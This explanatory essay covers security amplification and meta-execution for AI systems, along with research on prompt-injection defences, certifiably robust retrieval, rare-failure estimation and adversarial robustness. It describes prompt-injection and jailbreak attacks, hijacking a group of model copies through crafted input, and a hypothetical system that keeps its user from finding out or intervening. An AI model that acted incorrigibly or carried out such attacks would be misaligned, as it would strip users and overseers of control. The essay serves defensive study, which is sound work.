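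Most shared mistakes like this are benign, and no single one would let an attacker argue for whatever they like. The dangerous ones are false beliefs about when to obey, whom to trust or what counts as help, because an argument built on one could turn every copy against the user. An assessor can look for fixed points by giving the system arguments whose conclusions are known to be false, reviewing each one at several levels of abstraction and recording how many survive each level. If the number falls at every level, the reviews are helping. If it falls once and then stays flat, the remaining arguments probably rest on shared beliefs, and a reviewer with different training or evidence is more likely to catch them than another level of review.

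### The intuition that can't be split

The third candidate was a judgement that nobody can break into smaller steps. A person may be able to answer some questions within twenty seconds without knowing how they reached the answer. Most of these answers may be good, but some may be terrible. Christiano's example was a person who considers a thought experiment about simulations and torture, panics and gives an irrational answer. An attacker could make the whole decision depend on such a question.

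Even if the copies can't look inside the judgement, they can be careful with everything around it. Christiano suggested four precautions:

- Ask about many random variants of the question.
- Examine the question in the abstract for signs that intuition might be unreliable.
- Treat the reaction as one piece of evidence among several.
- Compare the reactions to a range of similar questions.

Random variants work well if the problem lies in the wording. If a copy panics at 20% of the variants, the majority of 11 reactions will be wrong only about 1% of the time. But if it panics at most of them, the majority will usually be wrong too. Christiano thought that if a reaction passes all these tests, it isn't clear why we should call it a vulnerability, though he didn't think anyone should feel entirely comfortable about that. His own example suggests a reason for discomfort, since a person who panics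 at every version of the thought experiment is consistent but still wrong.

Treating the reaction as evidence also works less well against an attacker than in ordinary use. Suppose copies feel that something is extraordinarily important in 90% of the cases where it really is, and in 5% of the cases where it isn't. The feeling should then raise a probability of one in 1,000 to only about 1.8%, which is far too low to justify anything drastic. But the 5% figure comes from ordinary questions. An attacker will look for unimportant questions that produce the feeling every time, and for those the feeling is no evidence. If copies discount the feeling by its false-alarm rate, the builder has to measure that rate on questions designed to provoke the reaction.

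### Trials, and why the scheme can't work alone

Christiano pointed out that people can act as the copies, so anyone can test these claims without waiting for better AI. He suggested two experiments. One would compare the decisions people make when they evaluate arguments in the abstract with those they make when they read the arguments directly. The other would test whether a person could make decisions through meta-execution without ever coming across a particular simple idea, even when someone designed the inputs to bring it up.

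The second experiment is easy to run with language models, because a program can record everything each copy reads and writes. An assessor could pick a harmless word, have attackers write documents meant to make the system produce it, and count how often it appears. The count should include the copies' written reasoning, since the word's appearance there may be enough to cause a failure.

Christiano spent part of the summer of 2016 trying out meta-execution in a programming project called dwimmer. This made him significantly more optimistic about his claims, though he remained unsure whether meta-execution was a practical way to automate programming. He published no measurements. He also warned that even if meta-execution worked, it would be hard to tell whether it made a system more secure.

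Christiano later noted that the scheme could not work on its own, but he did not say why. The likely reasons appear in *Prize for probable problems*, a 2018 contest in which he offered $10,000 for the best evidence that his approach to alignment was doomed. One problem he had already thought of was that some parts of human thinking might be too big to learn safely from a person and also impossible to split safely, which might make security amplification impossible.

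The commenter eric_langlois won $3,000 for arguing that meta-execution may be vulnerable even if no copy can be corrupted. An attacker may be able to encode a program in the input and get the copies to run it together without any of them noticing. William Saunders added that copies that see very little may also be worse at spotting such an input. In that case, hiding the input would make the whole system less safe even though each copy is safer.

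Another reply in that thread, almost certainly by Christiano, mentions an earlier comment that had ruled out some of his arguments about security amplification. He wrote that it "forced me to lower my overall goals", but he believed that the scheme survived in a slightly different form. That form is probably the one in *Universality and security amplification*, in which the copies keep splitting tasks even when doing so makes the system lose some abilities.

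The largest prize, $5,000, went to Wei Dai, another forum writer, for *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* and the discussion around it. Dai doubted that copies that see only small pieces of the input could learn enough about what people mean by "helpful". In reply, Christiano conceded the more basic point that a giant organisation of aligned agents can itself be unaligned, as can a long computation that a single aligned person carries out. So even if meta-execution protected every copy from corruption, the system they make up could still be incorrigible.

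## Guarding against failures that no single copy shows

Langlois's objection in *Prize for probable problems* starts from the argument that meta-execution is Turing complete, meaning that it can carry out any computation given enough time and memory. Even very simple systems often have this property. A Turing machine, the standard simple model of a computer, has a tape of symbols, a marker at one position on the tape, and a table of rules for what to write and which way to move. Meta-execution could simulate one by using one pointer for the tape and another for the marker's position. One copy would read the current symbol, another would find the matching rule, and another would return a new tape with one symbol changed.

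No copy in this arrangement has anything to object to, because looking up a rule in a table is harmless and a copy that does so can't tell what the whole computation is for. Yet the computation could produce any output, including a reply that misleads the engineer about the overflow valve. The copies' budget limits the length of such a computation but doesn't prevent it. If each step takes five operations, a budget of a billion operations allows 200 million steps.

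Langlois compared this to return-oriented programming, in which an attacker controls the order in which fragments of an existing, trusted program run, without adding any code. That control is often enough to make the program compute anything.

Turing completeness, the ability to run any program, is common to ordinary programming languages and becomes a weakness only when the input decides which program runs. Langlois accepted that a particular group of copies might not be Turing complete, even though the framework is. A group that always asks the same ten questions about a page can't do much else. But Langlois suspected that any group useful for general questions would be Turing complete. Langlois argued by analogy with ordinary software and gave no example of an input that takes over a group in this way.

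Saunders's warning about narrow views applies if the builder accepts that the system is Turing complete and hopes that bad inputs are rare or seldom work. Someone who read all of page 47 might wonder why a drainage report contains a long table of symbols and rules, but a copy that sees only one cell won't. The builder could give one extra copy the whole page, take away its tools, and let it report only whether the page contains off-topic material. If the page corrupts that copy, the builder loses a warning, but the rest of the system is no worse off than before.

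### Honest steps that add up to a bad plan

Christiano described two other ways a group can become incorrigible while every member behaves well, and he didn't think his list was complete.

In the first, the group unintentionally selects for certain patterns. Copies pass one another advice, plans and ways of phrasing questions, and what spreads is whatever copies find worth repeating. Suppose each copy that receives a piece of advice passes it on to 1.1 others on average. After 50 rounds, about 117 copies are receiving it, while advice passed on to only 0.9 others has almost certainly died out. Advice that copies keep repeating will spread whether or not it helps the user. Christiano feared that such patterns could become powerful and pursue their own goals. He thought that applying reliability and security amplification to whole groups, and not only to single copies, would probably solve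 this, but he found the problem confusing and lacked the tools to analyse it.

The other route is a harmless-looking way of splitting a task. A copy asks "What does the user want?" and gets back a description of the user's values, [V]. It then asks another copy "What behaviour is best according to [V]?" and acts on the answer. The copies that answer these questions may both do so honestly and well.

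The second question treats [V] as final, though it is only an estimate. If the user corrected [V], the system would start doing things that score lower by the old estimate, so the behaviour that scores best by [V] may include keeping the user from finding out or intervening. Christiano thought this question would never be reliably corrigible, even if the estimate was very good and the system searched only mildly for the best behaviour.

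He would instead ask, "Given that my best guess about the user's values is [V], what should I do?" Suppose the system guesses that the engineer wants revised drawings sent to the contractor today. Sending them scores 10 if the guess is right and −50 if it is wrong, and asking the engineer first lowers the score by 1. A copy that treats the guess as certain scores sending at 10 and asking at 9, so it sends the drawings. A copy that gives the guess an 80% chance of being right scores sending at −2 and asking at 7, so it asks.

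Uncertainty alone doesn't solve the problem. If the copy is 99.9% sure of its guess, sending the drawings scores 9.94 and asking first scores 8.99, so it sends them without asking, even though its confidence may be unjustified. Christiano said that the copy must also represent [V] as a guess about this user's values, because otherwise it has no reason to treat the user's answers as information about [V]. It should also avoid incorrigible steps while it plans. If its reasoning leads it to make sure that the user can't stop it, it should recognise that step as bad, however well the plan scores.

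Wei Dai asked how this differed from ordinary attempts to learn a user's values. Christiano answered partly that copies could block incorrigible steps as they planned, but he admitted that he didn't know exactly what an overseer should do to be corrigible. He concluded that the overseer must not only be sensible but also understand which kinds of optimisation cause the problem, and he expected that understanding to require progress in theory.

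Voting can't catch this failure, because three honest copies would all answer the bad question honestly. An assessor should examine the questions that copies send one another as well as the answers, starting with questions that ask for the best action by some fixed measure without mentioning where the measure came from or who could correct it.

### Fixing the plan before reading the text

Security researchers have developed a more practical answer to Langlois's problem while trying to protect AI agents from prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions contained in text it reads. They have the agent choose its steps before it reads anything untrustworthy, so what it reads can affect the results of those steps but not the choice of steps.

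Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, start from the principle that once an agent has read untrusted input, that input must be unable to trigger any consequential action. They doubt that general-purpose agents built on current language models can offer reliable guarantees, so their designs deliberately limit what an agent can do:

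| Design | What untrusted text can still affect | What the builder gives up |
|---|---|---|
| The model picks actions from a fixed list and never sees their results | Nothing, unless the text is in the user's request | Any use of the results in later steps |
| The model writes a plan first and then carries it out | The content and details of the planned actions | Steps that depend on what earlier steps find |
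| A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a yes or no | The verdict on that document | Tasks that don't divide up by document |
| A model with tools handles text only by reference, and a model without tools reads it | The values that the reading model returns | The planning model's own judgement of the text |
| The system deletes the user's request after acting on it | The choice of action, but not the final reply | Replies that respond to details of the request |

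In one example, a user asks an assistant to send today's schedule to the user's boss. Before it opens the calendar, the assistant plans two steps, reading the calendar and sending an email to the boss's address. Text hidden in a calendar entry can't add a third step or change the recipient, but it can still change what the email says.

Handling text by reference closely resembles meta-execution. The privileged model, which plans and can call tools, uses a quarantined model, which has no tools, to find something in the text, such as an email address. An ordinary program stores the answer under a label for the privileged model to work with, then fills in the real address when the email is sent. The privileged model can never read the text that a label stands for, so nothing in that text can influence its plan, whereas in meta-execution any copy can follow a pointer, read what is there and decide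 what to do next.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025 in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, takes this further. The privileged model writes its whole plan as a program in a restricted version of Python. An interpreter runs the program and checks each tool call against a policy that depends on where the data came from. A policy could, for instance, block sending the engineer's private notes to an address that came from page 47. This control is finer than a sandbox's, which might allow email in general and so let through a plausible email that leaks the notes.

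CaMeL leaves the language model unchanged, so a builder can use it with a model whose inner workings are inaccessible. However, *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python programs can change the types of their data and inspect themselves as they run. That makes it hard to prove in advance where information can flow, so the paper favours a stricter language.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues analyzed ten applications by hand without running a benchmark, so they describe each design's drawbacks only qualitatively. In an assistant that screens job applications, a separate model turns each résumé into fixed fields such as years of experience. A dishonest applicant can still exaggerate, but can't add instructions that push other applicants down the list. In a coding assistant, the safest design they consider shows the main model outside code only as a formal description of its functions,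 for example with names limited to 30 characters. That leaves almost no room for hidden instructions, but the assistant loses the explanations and examples that programmers rely on.

### How much work can be planned in advance

A fixed plan is useful only if the system can write it without seeing the text. In *Position*, Piet, Chow and colleagues (2026) estimated how often this is possible for agents that use websites. Most such agents look at the current page before choosing each action, so other people's text reaches the model while it is deciding what to do. Piet and colleagues propose that agents "compile" each task instead. A model reads the user's request and a description of the website's functions, then writes a complete program before it sees any live page. An interpreter that can't run newly generated code then carries out the program. Where the program has to interpret text, it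 calls a model that has no tools, and the interpreter rejects any reply that isn't in the expected format.

Six people sorted the 860 tasks in WebArena, a set of test websites that includes a shop, a forum and a code repository. They judged that an ordinary program could do 699 of the tasks (81%) without calling a model while it ran, and that the other 161 needed a model to interpret text but not to make a new plan partway through. They worked from the task descriptions, and no agent attempted the tasks. They also assumed that every website offered a complete set of documented functions.

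Real websites fall well short of that assumption. The test forum's own interface has 16 functions, which are enough for only 33% of its 129 tasks. A builder can write the missing functions by automating mouse clicks, but those functions break when the site changes. If a model writes them while looking at live pages, a comment on one of those pages could corrupt a function that every later task uses. Piet and colleagues therefore want people to write such functions by hand or check them before use.

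Compiled programs are also less flexible. If a user asks for "furnture", the program may search for that word, find nothing and stop, while an ordinary agent would notice the mistake and search again. Piet and colleagues suggest asking the user about unclear requests before compiling, building retries into the program, or running several versions of it when repeating an action does no harm.

An amplified system is likely to get worse results than these, because it spends most of its time reading. The tasks on WebArena's copy of Wikipedia are the closest to that kind of work, and 21 of the 23 needed a model to interpret text. No task needed a new plan, but that may be because the benchmark's tasks have clear goals written in advance.

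Compiling addresses Langlois's objection directly, because text that can't choose the next step can't set off a new computation. But this works only if the program is limited. Piet and colleagues warn that a program that can call arbitrary agents and carry out whatever they return is no safer than the usual loop. A builder would also have to look out for less obvious versions of this problem, such as a loop that keeps asking a quarantined model for the document's next instruction.

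Compiling doesn't prevent the bad split over the user's values. A planner could write "find out what the user wants" and "do what is best by that" as the first two lines of its program, even without reading any untrusted text. But a person or a separate model can look for such a pair of lines before the interpreter runs them, which is much easier than checking a conversation among thousands of copies.

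### Reading each source alone

In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a system looks up passages from the web or a database before answering a question. Many such systems give all the passages to a language model at once, so one bad passage can affect how the model reads the others. *Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) shows how to limit this with a method called RobustRAG. A model answers the question separately from each passage, or from each small group of passages, and a fixed procedure combines the answers.

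For multiple-choice questions, the procedure is a majority vote, and the guarantee follows from counting votes. Suppose the system retrieves ten passages and an attacker can insert one, which pushes out the lowest-ranked passage. If six of the nine untouched passages support answer A and two support answer B, the attacker can raise B to three votes at most, so A wins whatever the inserted passage contains. In general, the leading answer is safe if its lead among the untouched passages is larger than the number of corrupted ones. If five of the ten are corrupted, the lead among the other five cannot be more than five, so the guarantee cannot hold.

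Free-text answers are harder to count, because "Everest" and "the highest mountain is Mount Everest" are the same answer in different words. RobustRAG extracts the keywords from each separate answer and keeps those that appear in enough answers. The model then answers the question from those keywords, without seeing the passages again. If a keyword must appear in at least two answers, one corrupted passage can't introduce a word that no other answer contains.

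But it can give a second vote to a word that appeared in one honest answer. To certify a question, Xiang and colleagues list every word the attacker could push over the threshold this way, try every combination, and record the worst resulting answer. If there are too many combinations, they count the question as uncertified. The result holds even for an attacker who knows the whole defence, because the calculation covers every set of keywords an attack could produce.

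They tested this on 100 questions about recent news, with ten passages per question and at most one of them corrupted. RobustRAG, using keywords and a Mistral model with seven billion parameters, answered 71% correctly when nobody attacked it, compared with 69% for the same model reading all the passages together. For 38% of the questions, they could certify that no single corrupted passage would make the answer wrong. When they tried two actual kinds of attack, RobustRAG still got 72% right, while the undefended model fell to 5% and 16%. The certified 38% is a lower bound, so accuracy under the worst possible attack may be well above it. The 72% covers only those two attacks, and a better attack might do more damage.

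The method reduces performance only a little on short answers but more on longer ones. When the model wrote short biographies, the keyword version lowered its quality score from 78.4 to 64.8 out of 100, because a list of keywords loses much of what a paragraph contains. A second version, which adds up the probabilities the model gives to each possible next word after reading each passage, scored up to 71.2. Putting three passages in each group removed this second version's seven-point loss of accuracy on the news questions but weakened the guarantee, since one bad passage then corrupts a larger share of the answers. The defended systems took between 1.2 and 3.7 times as long to answer.

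*ReliabilityRAG* (Shen, Imana and colleagues, 2025) keeps more of the text. It also gets a separate answer from each document, but then uses a classifier to find pairs of answers that contradict each other. It picks the largest set of documents with no contradictions, preferring highly ranked ones in a tie, and gives the whole set to the model. With GPT-4o-mini, its biographies scored 80.1 without an attack, compared with 61.2 for RobustRAG. They scored 77.9 when the attacker controlled the top-ranked document.

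The guarantee is weaker because it depends on the classifier. With a perfect classifier, the method would select exactly the honest documents as long as they were a majority. Shen and colleagues proved that, with an imperfect one, the chance of choosing a bad document shrinks quickly as the number of documents grows, if at most a fifth are corrupted and the classifier's error rates are low enough. But the allowed error rate falls as documents are added. With eight honest documents, the classifier must falsely flag a contradiction between two honest answers less than one time in 16, and with 16, less than one time in 32. Their classifier is right about 91% of the time on a standard test and 70% on a deliberately difficult one. Those tests don't measure quite the same errors, but they give little reason to think the condition holds.

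*PRA-RAG* (Tan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) combines passages before the model answers. It converts each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, forms every combination of a few passages, and chooses one near the centre of the majority. Combinations containing only honest passages must outnumber the rest. If two of ten passages are bad, 28 of the 45 possible pairs are entirely honest, but only 56 of the 120 possible sets of three are, so the method needs pairs. With a fifth of the passages poisoned, it answered 71% of questions correctly on one dataset and gave the attacker's intended answer 1% of the time. However, the proof limits only how far an attacker can shift the combined numbers, and a small shift could still change the model's answer. Tan and colleagues also designed the method more to counter false passages than hidden instructions.

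### False data, and plans that depend on the text

These designs keep the system from following instructions in the text it reads, but not from relying on false information there. If page 47 gives the wrong pressure rating for the overflow valve, a compiled program will copy the wrong number into the engineer's summary. Piet and colleagues describe a similar case, in which a quarantined model wrongly reports that a proposed software change is sound. The program then approves the change, which is a bad result even though the user had allowed every step the program took.

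Isolated reading helps with false data when several independent sources cover the same fact. Xiang and colleagues point out that neither people nor machines can answer reliably from the passages alone unless the useful honest ones outnumber the bad ones. The valve's rating may appear only on page 47, and then no other passage can outvote a false value there. Isolation also works poorly when an answer combines facts from several passages, because no isolated reader sees them together. Xiang and colleagues suggest splitting such a question into simpler ones and defending each separately, but every intermediate answer would then need enough sources of its own.

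A builder can limit the damage from false data by restricting what the system may do. If the engineer's system may only draft a change, a false rating leads to a bad draft, which the engineer can check against the valve itself. Asking a person to confirm every action is less useful, because tired or overloaded people approve things they shouldn't.

The other open case is a task whose plan has to come from the text. In an example from Piet and colleagues, a user asks an agent to read some emails and complete all the action items in them. No one can write the full program in advance, because the action items are unknown until the agent reads the emails. For open-ended exploration too, they recommend an ordinary step-by-step agent with fewer permissions. If a compiled program fails unexpectedly, they recommend that the system stop and report the error, or write a new program from trusted information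 such as an error code and the user's explanation. As a last resort, the user could let the agent choose its steps as it goes, with read-only permission or with a confirmation before each change.

This problem comes up constantly in amplified systems, because how a copy splits a hard question usually depends on earlier answers. A compromise is to let the planner see only a few answers of a restricted kind before it plans the next stage. If the planner sees ten yes-or-no answers, the text can lead it to at most 1,024 plans, and a builder could test a good share of them. If it sees a hundred such answers, there are up to about 10^30 possible plans, far too many to test, and Langlois's worry applies again.

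## Choosing and testing a limit on input size

Splitting an input helps only if the pieces are too small to corrupt the copies that read them. A builder therefore has to choose a size limit and test it. In *Universality and security amplification*, Christiano argued that a suitable limit should exist and guessed its rough size.

### The argument by induction

Christiano measures a question's complexity by how unusual it is. In his argument, k₀ is the highest complexity among questions too simple to split, and k₁ is the complexity of the simplest attack on one copy. Christiano hoped that k₁ is larger than k₀, so that copies can safely answer everything they can't split. The group splits any more complex question repeatedly until every piece has a complexity below k₁. No copy then reads an attack, so an input that corrupts the group must be more complex than one that corrupts a single copy.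 The builder can then distil the group into a new model and repeat the argument.

The gain in each round depends on how much simpler the pieces are. If complexity is measured in bits, each extra bit doubles the number of random tries needed to find a question. If the pieces were always at least one bit simpler, the number of tries needed to find an attack would at least double each round, which is the rate Christiano wanted. But if the gain is half a bit in one round, a quarter of a bit in the next, and so on, all the rounds together add less than one bit.

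The argument has five requirements:

1. A procedure for splitting questions.
2. A suitable definition of complexity.
3. A reason to think that every question more complex than k₀ splits into strictly simpler pieces.
4. A reason to think that every question simpler than k₀ is safe.
5. A reason to think that a group of corrigible copies is itself corrigible.

Meta-execution is Christiano's candidate for the procedure. The fifth requirement can fail even when every copy is honest, as it did with the badly split question about the user's values. The choice of limit depends mainly on the other three requirements.

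### How much a subquestion must leave out

The better a subquestion hides the question it came from, the simpler it is by Christiano's definition, k(Q) = −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the chance of picking Q at random. Suppose M equally likely questions, with N subquestions each, all lead to the subquestion Q′. His inequality then becomes

k(Q′) ≤ k(Q) − log₂(M/2N).

When N is 16, this guarantees that Q′ is simpler only if M is above 32, which is the five-bit limit again.

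Christiano's example is the subquestion "when did [a] happen?", which could come up while answering whether [a] caused the Great Depression or whether [a] resulted from the Spanish flu. If 32,000 equally likely questions could lead to this subquestion, it is at least ten bits simpler than any of them. If only eight could, the formula allows it to be up to two bits more complex. Splitting questions into more parts makes the condition stricter. With 1,000 subquestions per question, each subquestion has to discard about 11 bits.

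Random wording also lowers a message's complexity. Christiano extended the definition to distributions by setting the complexity of a distribution η to the largest value of log(η(Q)/µ(Q)) over all Q. By that measure, if a copy picks uniformly at random among 1,000 equally unusual wordings, the message is about ten bits simpler than any one of them.

Christiano hoped for a better definition, which he thought would need the network linking questions to subquestions to be a small-set expander, meaning that most links from any small group of points lead outside the group. The subquestions of a few strange questions would then also come up in a great many ordinary questions.

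The current definition is also a weak measure of security, because it is based on how long an attack would take to find by picking questions at random, and attackers don't pick at random. Someone with a copy of the model can calculate which changes to a text make a bad reply more likely. They may quickly find a garbled string that no person would type, even though it is extremely complex by Christiano's definition. A builder can avoid this problem by having a program reject every input outside a fixed set, however the attacker found it.

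### How many inputs to allow

Christiano felt fairly safe assuming that a set of 10⁸ questions contained no attack and fairly unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰, and he wasn't sure where in between attacks would start to appear. These figures are intuitions about a thoughtful person who had been briefed on every known danger, so they may not apply to a language model.

William Saunders called an overseer with this kind of restriction a low-bandwidth overseer. It sees only inputs from a limited set, and the limit covers the replies it gets from other copies as well as the original question. It can pass on anything else without looking at it. A high-bandwidth overseer, by contrast, reads as much as it can in the time allowed. Saunders worked out roughly what Christiano's two figures mean in practice:

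| Kind of input | About 10⁸ possible inputs | About 10³⁰ possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Typical English text | 10 words | 38 words |
| Any words from a list of 10,000 | 2 words | 7 words |
| Any lowercase letters | 5 letters | 20 letters |
| Any greyscale pixels with 16 shades | 6 pixels | 24 pixels |

The same size limit allows more words of ordinary English than of arbitrary phrases, because each word in ordinary English is partly predictable from the ones before it. But a program can check that both words are on a list much more easily than it can check that a sentence is typical. If the attacker can write anything, the row for arbitrary words is the safer guide.

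The limit has to cover everything a copy reads before it finishes, because an attack can be a sequence of messages. A copy that reads four messages, each from a set of 10⁸, could see any of 10³² sequences, which is more than the number Christiano worried about. For a planner that reads only yes-or-no answers, a limit of 10⁸ sequences allows about 26 answers.

### Searching the allowed inputs

Christiano proposed a brute-force search for attacks. A tester writing a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten testers produce about two million. He suspected that testers who made some effort to find attacks would find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as random questions would. If so, ten testers would find as many attacks in a year as 20 million to two billion random questions would. He therefore thought it would be easy to check whether 100 million random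 questions contain an attack, and said he would be surprised if a careful overseer failed.

If a copy doesn't fail on any of n random inputs, an assessor can be 95% confident that its failure rate on such inputs is below about 3/n, because a higher rate would have produced at least one failure more than 95% of the time. After 10⁸ random inputs with no failures, that bound is about three in 10⁸. A system that makes a million calls on similar inputs could still fail about 3% of the time if the faults are independent and one bad call spoils the answer.

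This bound gives much less protection against an adversary, who only needs to find one bad input. If the allowed set has 10³⁰ members, a failure rate of three in 10⁸ would leave 3 × 10²² inputs that work as attacks.

With a set of 10⁸ inputs, the assessor can test every one. Going through them in order works better than drawing them at random, since 10⁸ random draws would miss about 37% of them. One run per input isn't enough, because a copy may fail on an input only some of the time. Voting among copies can handle inputs on which they fail well under half the time, so the search mainly has to find inputs with higher failure rates. If the assessor runs each input ten times, an input on which copies fail half the time has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of producing no failures. The ten runs per input take a billion short calls in total, which a program making 11,600 calls a second would finish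 in a day.

Testing every input also answers an objection that Wei Dai raised to red teams, testers who act as attackers. Christiano wanted systems to withstand any attacker no smarter than the best AI that the available computing power could produce. Dai pointed out that a red team finds only the kinds of weakness it is capable of finding, so a cleverer attacker could find others. If the assessor has tested every input in a set, a cleverer attacker has very little left to find there. Dai also worried that some catastrophic replies may look harmless to the person or model judging them, and those would still pass the test.

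### Estimating failures too rare to observe

A builder who needs to allow more than about 10⁸ inputs can't test them all and has to estimate how often copies fail. A failure can be rare because copies seldom produce it on a given input, or because few inputs cause it. These two kinds of rare failure require different estimation methods.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, studied failures that are rare on a given input. They gave five small models 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks. When Llama-3.1-8B gave only its most likely reply, it complied with 1.6% of the requests. When they sampled 10,000 replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74.0% of them. For Phi-4 the share rose from 1.0% to 27.1%. Voting can remove chance failures like these. If a copy complies once in 10,000 tries, at least two of three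 independent copies will comply about three times in 100 million.

To avoid taking 10,000 samples each time, Angell and colleagues used importance sampling. They altered the model's internal activations to make harmful replies more common, sampled from this unsafe version, and multiplied each harmful reply by the ratio

(probability under the original model) ÷ (probability under the unsafe version).

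Suppose the original fails once in 10,000 tries and the unsafe version fails half the time. A typical harmful reply then has a ratio of about 1/5,000. Averaging over all the samples, with the harmless half counted as zero, gives 1 in 10,000. The method matched the results of plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples.

The same work shows why a limit has to count every wording as a separate input. When another model rephrased the requests without trying to make them more effective, the risk often changed by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4's estimated chance of giving a harmful answer to one request about spreading xenophobic attitudes was about one in a million, but it was 19% for the worst of 25 rephrasings. The lower figure is less certain because 10,000 ordinary samples are too few to check it, but a builder who tests one wording still learns little about the others.

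Later methods can estimate the probability of much rarer events. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) retrain the model's weights to make the event common, with a penalty that keeps the retrained version close to the original. They need only a signal of whether the model is getting closer to producing the event, whereas Angell and colleagues need examples of the failure to build their unsafe version, and these are hard to get when the failure is very rare. On events with probabilities between 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹, such as particular words appearing in the output, Yang and colleagues' method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even counting the retraining. With 128 samples per estimate, its estimates for the rarest events were typically within a factor of 16 of the true probability. But they tested only two models,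 the larger with 2.6 billion parameters, and the method can badly underestimate the probability if the retrained model never fails in some way that the original does.

Another option is to forecast from a smaller test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) measure each input's elicitation probability, the chance that it produces the bad behaviour on one try, and track how the highest of these probabilities rises as the number of inputs grows. Suppose the worst input in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁶ and the worst in 1,000 has 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the method assumes that it will shrink by another third with every further tenfold increase. It therefore predicts about 0.2% for the worst of 10,000 inputs and about 1.7% for the worst of 100,000. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities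 in the test.

Jones and colleagues used at most 1,000 inputs to forecast the worst among up to 90,000, and their forecasts came within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the inputs. They tested extrapolations of up to a thousandfold, so an assessor might reasonably test a million allowed inputs and forecast the worst of 100 million. The method assumes that later inputs come from the same source as the tested ones, and they didn't test it against attackers who adapt. A builder could therefore use it to predict how a limit will hold up in ordinary use, but an attacker can choose inputs from the part of the allowed set that the test hardly covered.

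Making the estimate may itself be risky if the agent can take real actions. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) points out that importance sampling deliberately causes many failures during testing, which may be dangerous if the failures are severe. It proposes training agents so that a small set of new tasks is enough to forecast their worst case.

The Alignment Research Center, which Christiano founded, has focused on failures that few inputs cause. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tried to estimate how often random inputs would make a small model choose a particular next word or word fragment. They ran about four billion random inputs to measure the true probabilities, which ranged from 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵. Each estimation method could use only about 65,000 model calls, too few for plain sampling to find most of the events even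 once. Importance sampling, this time by searching for inputs that cause the output, did best.

Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which fits a statistical model to the network's internal activity and calculates how often that activity would lead to the rare output, without finding an input that does so. They kept working on it despite its weaker results because some bad inputs are practically impossible to find. Their example was a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a scrambled summary of its input. Nobody can find an input that gives a chosen hash, but it is easy to estimate how many do by treating the output as random. A method that works without searching would be very useful for detecting hidden triggers, because an attacker who planted one would already know an input that no search could find. The estimate might still be far too small to notice, since a single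 trigger among 10³⁰ inputs has a probability of 10⁻³⁰.

Wu and Hilton noted that their setup was unrealistic because it used randomly assembled inputs and single-word outputs. A low-bandwidth overseer is unusually close to that setup, since the overseer might read two words from a fixed list and answer yes or no. Their methods may therefore suit amplified systems better than ordinary chatbots.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) ran the older methods on the same test and found that the importance-sampling ones often returned exactly zero for the rarest outputs. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but usually overestimated. Their own method works in stages, like calculating a one-in-a-million chance as six successive chances of one in ten. At each stage it keeps the internal states closest to producing the output, varies them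 slightly and measures what share get closer still. When overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, this method had the lowest error on two of the three models and tied on the third. When underestimates counted for much more, activation extrapolation did better. Underestimates probably should count for much more when setting a security limit, because an estimate of zero could persuade a builder to allow inputs that contain attacks.

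Some newer work uses no samples. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (2026), Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, including Christiano, calculate how a network's weights transform the whole distribution of inputs, layer by layer. With about as much compute as 5,700 samples would take, they estimated probabilities near two in a million with a relative error under 30%. Plain sampling with the same compute would almost always give an estimate of zero. The networks had random weights, though, and the method doesn't yet work well on trained ones. They hope eventually to train models directly against such estimates, so that a model could learn to avoid a failure that never occurred in training.

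### Measuring security before and after

Besides limiting input size, a builder needs to know whether the whole system, with its extra computation, is harder to attack than a single copy. The closest large experiment gave single models more time to think. OpenAI published it in January 2025 as *Trading inference-time compute for adversarial robustness*, by Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues. They attacked two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, while varying how much the models reasoned before answering. They didn't train the models against the attacks.

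In one set of tests, the model had to solve an arithmetic problem and ignore a marked passage from an attacker, which might try to make it answer 42. Longer attacks worked more often, but at any fixed attack length, the success rate fell towards zero as the model reasoned more. The same happened in most tests where web pages contained hidden instructions.

Forty human testers also attacked o1-preview at five levels of reasoning, without knowing which level they faced. They needed an average of 11.0 attempts per success at the lowest level and 22.6 at the highest. The three levels in between took 15.6 to 16.8 attempts and were practically indistinguishable. With only 20 successes at each level, the doubling is uncertain. Attacks that had worked elsewhere also carried over less well to the higher levels, with 36% of them succeeding at the lowest level and 19% at the highest.

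So the extra reasoning probably doubled the work of finding an attack, which is about what Christiano wanted from one round of amplification. But the results table only numbers the levels 1 to 5, so it doesn't show how much computation the doubling required.

The gain disappeared in some cases. When an attacking model could rephrase harmful requests freely, it usually succeeded within a few attempts however long the target reasoned. Zaremba and colleagues blamed ambiguous rules, since the policy arguably allowed much of the information these requests sought. More computation helps a model apply a rule but can't settle what the rule should be. They also found that an attacker could make o1-mini easier to fool by persuading it to think less. At most levels, the 5% of runs with the longest reasoning were more vulnerable than typical runs, apparently because the model had got stuck in unproductive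 loops. An attacker could try to make an amplified system use too little of its budget or waste it, so the builder should log how much each question uses and investigate unusually low or high figures.

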